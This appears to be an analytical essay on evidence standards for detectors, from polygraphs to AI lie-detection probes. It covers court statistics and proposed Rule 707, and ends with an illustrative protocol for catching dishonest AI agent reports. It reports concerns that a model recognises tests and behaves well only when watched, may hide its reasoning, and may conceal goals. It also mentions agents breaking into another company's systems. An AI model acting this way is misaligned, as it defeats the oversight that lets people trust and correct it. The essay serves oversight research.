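OpenAI's most prominent favourable result comes from a behavioural test, not a lie detector. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, calls Astra "our most aligned model". It cites a test of difficult or impossible tasks in which Astra never exceeded its authorisation, while its predecessor exceeded its own 48 percent of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more cautious. In an update six days after publication, OpenAI said the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

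Critics thought OpenAI had still overstated the importance of such results. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can draw broad conclusions about alignment from tests on everyday tasks. Transformer, a news site about AI, reported that Astra is very good at recognising tests, which raised concerns that it might behave well only to pass them.

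Some of the criticism comes closer to the first pattern. OpenAI had measured how often Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Another post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, suggests that Astra may be choosing not to mention this. The post argues that Astra solves hard problems with much less written reasoning than its predecessor, so it may be doing more of its thinking without writing it down. This is a good reason to treat a low rate of mentions as uninformative. A low rate would be evidence of concealment only if a high rate would have been reassuring, so a critic who would also find a high rate alarming cannot count both results against the model.

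Outsiders can rarely check these disputes with their own probe, because a probe needs the model's activations. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that companies resist giving auditors this access because they want to protect trade secrets and private data. In their experiments on four models, one layer of activations gave auditors most of the benefit for lie detection, and extra layers did not always help with unfamiliar lies. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, three outside researchers had six days to investigate seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

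## Evidence standards that would prevent asymmetric use

A rule can treat both sides alike as written while judges apply it more strictly to one side. The *Daubert* test of an expert's reliability does not distinguish between prosecution and defence, but *Navigating Expert Reliability* (Risinger, 2000) found that judges usually admitted the prosecution's experts and excluded the defendant's.

### Risinger's count of excluded experts

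Michael Risinger, a law professor at Seton Hall University, examined American court opinions that cited Daubert between July 1993 and August 1999. The table shows what happened in criminal cases when one side challenged the reliability of the other's expert evidence.

| Courts | Challenges to prosecution evidence | Prosecution won | Challenges to defence evidence | Defence won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
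| Federal appeals courts | 67 | 61 | 54 | 10 |
| Federal trial courts | 12 | 11 | 42 | 14 |
| State courts | 211 | 161 | 70 | About a quarter |

In the remaining federal trial case, the judge admitted the prosecution's evidence with restrictions. In seven of the ten defence wins on appeal, including the Houston drug case with the three passed polygraphs, the appeals court only told the trial judge to hold a hearing on reliability. Only one defendant won a new trial because a judge had wrongly excluded an expert, who would have testified about the weaknesses of handwriting identification.

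Federal judges were willing to exclude experts in civil cases, where defendants won nearly two-thirds of their challenges to plaintiffs' experts. But Risinger cautions that his counts do not prove a double standard. Prosecutors may offer sounder evidence, or object only to the worst defence experts. Appeals courts defer to trial judges. Prosecutors also cannot appeal an acquittal, so a defence expert who helped to win one never appears in an appeal ruling. The survey covers all kinds of expert evidence, so it cannot show how judges treat passing and failing results from the same detector.

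Later scholars, including Margaret Berger and Paul Giannelli in 2003, saw a similar gap between civil and criminal cases, but *A Tale of Two Dauberts* cites them for general observations that do not update Risinger's figures. *Daubert Strategies for the Criminal Defense Bar* advises lawyers that a challenge can be worthwhile even when they can predict "with near certainty" that the judge will side with the state.

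### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

Rule 702, the federal rule on expert witnesses, requires reliable methods, but it does not clearly apply when a police officer repeats what a computer program concluded. A committee of judges and lawyers drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The version published in 2025 would have held "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to the Rule 702 standard, according to the National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025). A program's conclusion about which contact mattered most to a conspiracy would need this scrutiny, but an exact copy of a phone's contents would not.

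According to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), the committee received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) summarises the arguments. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that prosecutors often rely on officers who know how to operate a tool but not how it works, and wanted to require an expert. The Justice Department thought the rule vague and premature. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers feared that it would encourage parties not to use experts. Andrea Roth, the law professor who had the original idea for the rule, replied that judges can already admit evidence from such tools without an expert.

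In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence. The party offering an AI system's output would have to give the other side reasonable notice and show that the output helps the jury, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. Showing this would ordinarily require an expert, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies.

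The committee did not publish the revised draft for comment. It decided to discuss the draft first with technologists and trial lawyers at a symposium, which LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* dates to October 2026. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

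Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes treating an AI system's statements as hearsay instead (Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). Witnesses generally cannot repeat what another person told them, and the same restriction, with its exceptions, would apply to what a chatbot told them. Ontario, Canada, is drafting its own rules on AI-generated evidence for civil cases (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

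### How Rule 707 would treat a defendant's evidence

Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* describes a hypothetical fraud trial in which the defence offers an AI-produced accounting report that contradicts the government's theory. Under the revised Rule 707, the defendant would have to notify the prosecution in advance and show that the report was more likely than not reliable, usually by hiring an expert. A prosecutor with an incriminating report would face the same requirements, but could usually meet them more easily. Roth asked for a good-cause exception to the notice requirement, because a defendant may not know before trial that they will need an expert.

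The draft also says little about how much a pass and a fail should each count. Its explanatory note suggests proving reliability with studies that show "a low rate of error". The strict polygraph in the spy example would do well on that measure, although its passes are almost worthless.

The rule would apply only to evidence that someone offers in court, so it would not help a defendant whose prosecutor leaves a favourable result in a file, an immigrant whom ICE detains despite a low risk score, or a student accused of using AI. Other standards could cover these cases.

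### Publish the error rates for passes and fails

One standard would require an institution that uses a detector to publish the detector's false positive and false negative rates, measured on cases like those the institution decides. Several commenters on Rule 707 asked for something similar. The lawyer James Beck pointed to a new reference manual for judges, which suggests asking whether both rates are known and how they relate to the case. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, wanted courts to check that developers had tested a system on data representative of the population in the case.

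Researchers have to measure a detector's error rates on cases where they know the truth. In Judicature's *Up to the Courts*, a judge recalls asking an expert for his error rate. The expert said it was zero, because every defendant he had testified against had been convicted.

Published rates would have helped in firearms cases if laboratories had reported each type of "inconclusive" result separately. Jurors could then have learned that clear disagreement between the marks is strong evidence for the defendant. The rates would not have helped Juan Rivera, because the two sides at his trial mainly disputed whether the semen came from the killer.

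### Agree beforehand what each result will count for

Before a test, the institution would write down how much a pass or a fail would change its estimate of guilt, and what it would do after each. Lawyers already do part of this when they agree in advance to admit a polygraph result whatever it is, as the Houston defendants offered to do. Such agreements usually settle whether a court will hear the result, but not how much weight to give it.

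Reviewers can check these commitments with the law of total probability. Suppose an agency thinks an employee is 30 percent likely to be a spy and plans to use the sensitive polygraph from the spy example. It should record an estimate of 68 percent after a fail and 9 percent after a pass. If it records 68 percent after a fail and 30 percent after a pass, a reviewer can reject the plan before anyone takes the test, because no detector could make both estimates correct.

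Such a commitment could have changed how the government handled the polygraph test Wen Ho Lee passed in December 1998. Officials would have had to decide in advance who would read the charts and what would happen if he passed. The FBI could still have found a scoring mistake, but it would have had to explain why its reading should replace the agreed one. An agreement would not have helped Scheffer, because the military ban applies even when both sides want to admit the result.

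### Record and disclose every test

A complete log would include failed, passed and inconclusive tests, and any abandoned analyses. In his comment on Rule 707, the lawyer Robert Thies asked for much of the necessary detail, including the system's version and settings, who ran it and any later changes. New Mexico's polygraph rule already requires anyone offering a result to list the examinee's earlier tests.

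The US Constitution requires prosecutors to disclose exculpatory evidence, as the Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). Other disclosure depends on statutes and court rules, which vary widely. According to *Discovery Reform*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), the federal system and most states let prosecutors withhold evidence that the defence needs. NACDL promotes a model law on open-file discovery, which gives the defence general access to the prosecution's file.

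The Brady rule is particularly weak when the evidence comes from a detector. *Wood v. Bartholomew* showed that prosecutors can treat a result as unimportant because a court would not admit it, so banning a detector's results from court can also make it easier for prosecutors to keep them from the defence. If the law required prosecutors to hand over the whole log, they would no longer have to judge which results might matter.

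Such a log would have shown John Willis's lawyer that the Chicago police laboratory had excluded Willis as the source of the semen. It would not have helped Orion Newby, because Adelphi University already had the two "human-written" results and failed to consider them.

Defendants need a narrower duty to disclose tests than prosecutors do, because a defendant who had to disclose every private test would be supplying evidence against themselves. Under New Mexico's approach, defendants can keep their tests private if they offer none as evidence, but those who offer a passed test must disclose the others. This removes most of the advantage of repeating a test in secret, although courts still depend on defendants and examiners to report honestly.

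### Give the accused access to the same tools

Roth suggested that judges applying Rule 707 consider whether independent experts have evaluated a system, whether the parties can get a research licence to test it, and whether its owner has explained how it works. The committee added versions of these suggestions to the note accompanying its revised draft.

Courts have dealt with the related question of whether defendants can examine the source code of DNA software. *Seeking the Source*, by Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, argues that criminal defendants have a constitutional right to source code. *Litigating DNA Software Panel* (Matthews, 2022) describes *United States v. Ellis* as the first federal case in which a court ordered disclosure of the code for TrueAllele, the program that excluded Johnny Lee Gates.

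An expert can look for mistakes in source code, but a defendant who wants an exculpatory result also needs to run the program. With access to Turnitin, Newby could have checked whether it flagged other essays he had written under a tutor's supervision. If it had, the flag on the disputed essay would have been much weaker evidence. Access would not have helped Lee much, who had already passed the government's own test.

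Unlimited private access to a detector would let a guilty person try different versions of a text or statement until one passed. An independent laboratory could run the tests for both sides and log them, so that both would have access but neither could test in secret.

### Give reasons for discounting a result

Officials would have to explain why they gave a result less weight than its published error rates support, as Kentucky judges already must when they depart from the lenient default. A useful explanation would identify a specific problem, such as undisclosed tests or a known countermeasure, estimate how much it weakens the result, and state whether it also weakens a failing result.

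Such a standard would have changed Newby's case, at least procedurally. Adelphi could not have just said that AI detectors are unreliable, because it was relying on one. It would have had to explain why it trusted Turnitin and the professor more than the two other detectors.

Having to give reasons did not stop ICE supervisors from overriding most release recommendations in New York in early 2017. Officials can get used to writing the same sentence in every file, so someone with the power to reject their explanations has to read them.

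### Audit overrides in both directions

An auditor would compare how often officials reject favourable results with how often they reject unfavourable ones. Risinger did something similar for judges' rulings on experts, and David Hausman made this comparison for ICE. If ICE had published such an audit in early 2017, the imbalance in its overrides would have been public about three years before the Velesaca lawsuit.

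Unequal override rates are a reason to investigate, but they don't prove asymmetric use. The two kinds of recommendation may have different error rates, or officials may be pursuing goals that the tool ignores, as some Virginia judges did. Auditors should work from the underlying scores, because an agency can eliminate overrides of release recommendations by removing the tool's option to recommend release. An audit needs many decisions, so it could not have shown whether the jury in Rivera's case treated the DNA exclusion fairly.

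### Should courts exclude weak detectors or admit them?

These standards govern how an institution uses a detector, but courts also have to decide whether to admit its results at all. They could exclude a weak detector's results for both sides, admit them for both, or admit them more readily for the accused.

Eight justices accepted exclusion for both sides in Scheffer's case. Three lawyers named Redgrave proposed a similar approach to AI in their comment on Rule 707. They would bar AI output as expert testimony but let human experts rely on it. Exclusion prevents selective reporting at trial, since nobody gains by hiding a result that no court will hear. But it deprives the accused of evidence that might raise a reasonable doubt, while police remain free to use a failed test to choose whom they investigate.

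In Gipson's case, Judge Cox favored admitting the results for both sides. This approach requires full disclosure of earlier tests, or each side will present only the results it likes. It also depends heavily on the published error rates being accurate. Suppose other evidence makes a defendant 85 percent likely to be guilty, and a court convicts above 95 percent. A fail on the sensitive polygraph would raise the probability to 96.6 percent, enough to convict. If the test actually flagged 32 percent of innocent people instead of the published 16, the correct figure would be 93.4 percent, and the court should have acquitted.

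Frederick Schauer's argument about brain scans supports the third option, letting the accused use evidence too weak for the prosecution. If 1,000 defendants are each 96 percent likely to be guilty on the other evidence, about 40 are innocent. About 34 of those 40 would pass the sensitive polygraph, but so would 192 of the 960 guilty defendants. If a pass led to acquittal, the court would free fewer than six guilty people for each innocent person it spared, whereas a 95 percent standard of proof implies that it should accept freeing up to 19.

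This option fits the presumption of innocence best but is the most vulnerable to selective reporting. A court could reduce that risk by admitting a defendant's passing result only if the defendant registered the test beforehand, disclosed any earlier tests, and allowed the prosecution to respond with its own results.

If jurors knew that everyone took the test and that only passes reached the court, they might also infer that a defendant who offered no pass had failed. Judges would therefore have to forbid prosecutors from mentioning that a defendant offered no test result, much as the military rule bars any mention that someone refused a polygraph.

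For criminal trials, the third option with these conditions is the most defensible if the detector does measurably better than chance. It gives the accused the benefit of uncertain error rates without letting them hide bad results. The argument does not apply to security screening or to decisions about releasing an AI model, where nobody is entitled to a presumption of innocence and a false pass may be the more harmful mistake. In those settings, institutions should count passes and failures at their measured strength and choose a cutoff for action based on the harm each kind of error would do.

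### A protocol for an AI honesty detector

The following example applies the standards to a company whose AI agents do office tasks and then report what they did. The company wants to use a probe to find dishonest reports. The numbers are invented.

The company defines a dishonest report as one that contradicts the agent's activity log on a point the agent had the information to get right. It runs the probe on 2,000 honest reports and sets the threshold so that the probe flags 5 percent of them. It then records the versions of the probe and the model, and does not change the definition or the threshold after seeing later results.

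**Validation on new cases.** An outside tester collects 1,000 honest and 400 dishonest reports that nobody used to train the probe or set its threshold. Half of the dishonest reports contain kinds of lies found in the probe's training data, and the other half contain unfamiliar kinds. The probe flags 60 of the honest reports, or 6 percent.

| Kind of lie | Lies flagged | A flag multiplies the odds of dishonesty by | A pass divides the odds by |
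|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 170 of 200 | 14.2 | 6.3 |
| Unfamiliar | 70 of 200 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The company chooses two likelihood ratios, one for flags and one for passes. It cannot know what kinds of lie its agents will tell, so it takes both from the second row. Mixing rows, by using 14.2 for flags and 1.4 for passes, would be inconsistent. The sample is also small, so the probe's true catch rate for unfamiliar lies could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 42 percent, and a pass would then divide the odds by between 1.3 and 1.6.

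Earlier manual checks suggest that 2 percent of reports are dishonest. A flag raises the chance that a report is dishonest to 10.6 percent, and a pass lowers it to 1.4 percent. The company agrees in writing that a person will check the log behind every flagged report and that staff will check 1 in 20 of the reports that pass, down from 1 in 10 before it had the probe. A flag alone is not grounds for withdrawing the model, since about nine in ten flags will be false, and a pass does not certify that the model is honest.

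**Staff log every run**, including repeated and abandoned ones, and record each score and the outcome of each manual check. Anyone who departs from the agreed weights has to enter a reason. An outside auditor compares how often staff dismiss flags with how often they disregard passes. The auditor also uses the random checks of passed reports to find missed lies and update the false negative rate.

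The company has to repeat the validation whenever it changes the model or the probe, especially if it has trained the model against the probe. The validation figures apply only to reports that someone can check against a log. A regulator who wanted to use the probe on a model's denial that it has a hidden goal would need a separate validation, perhaps on models that researchers had trained to conceal such a goal.
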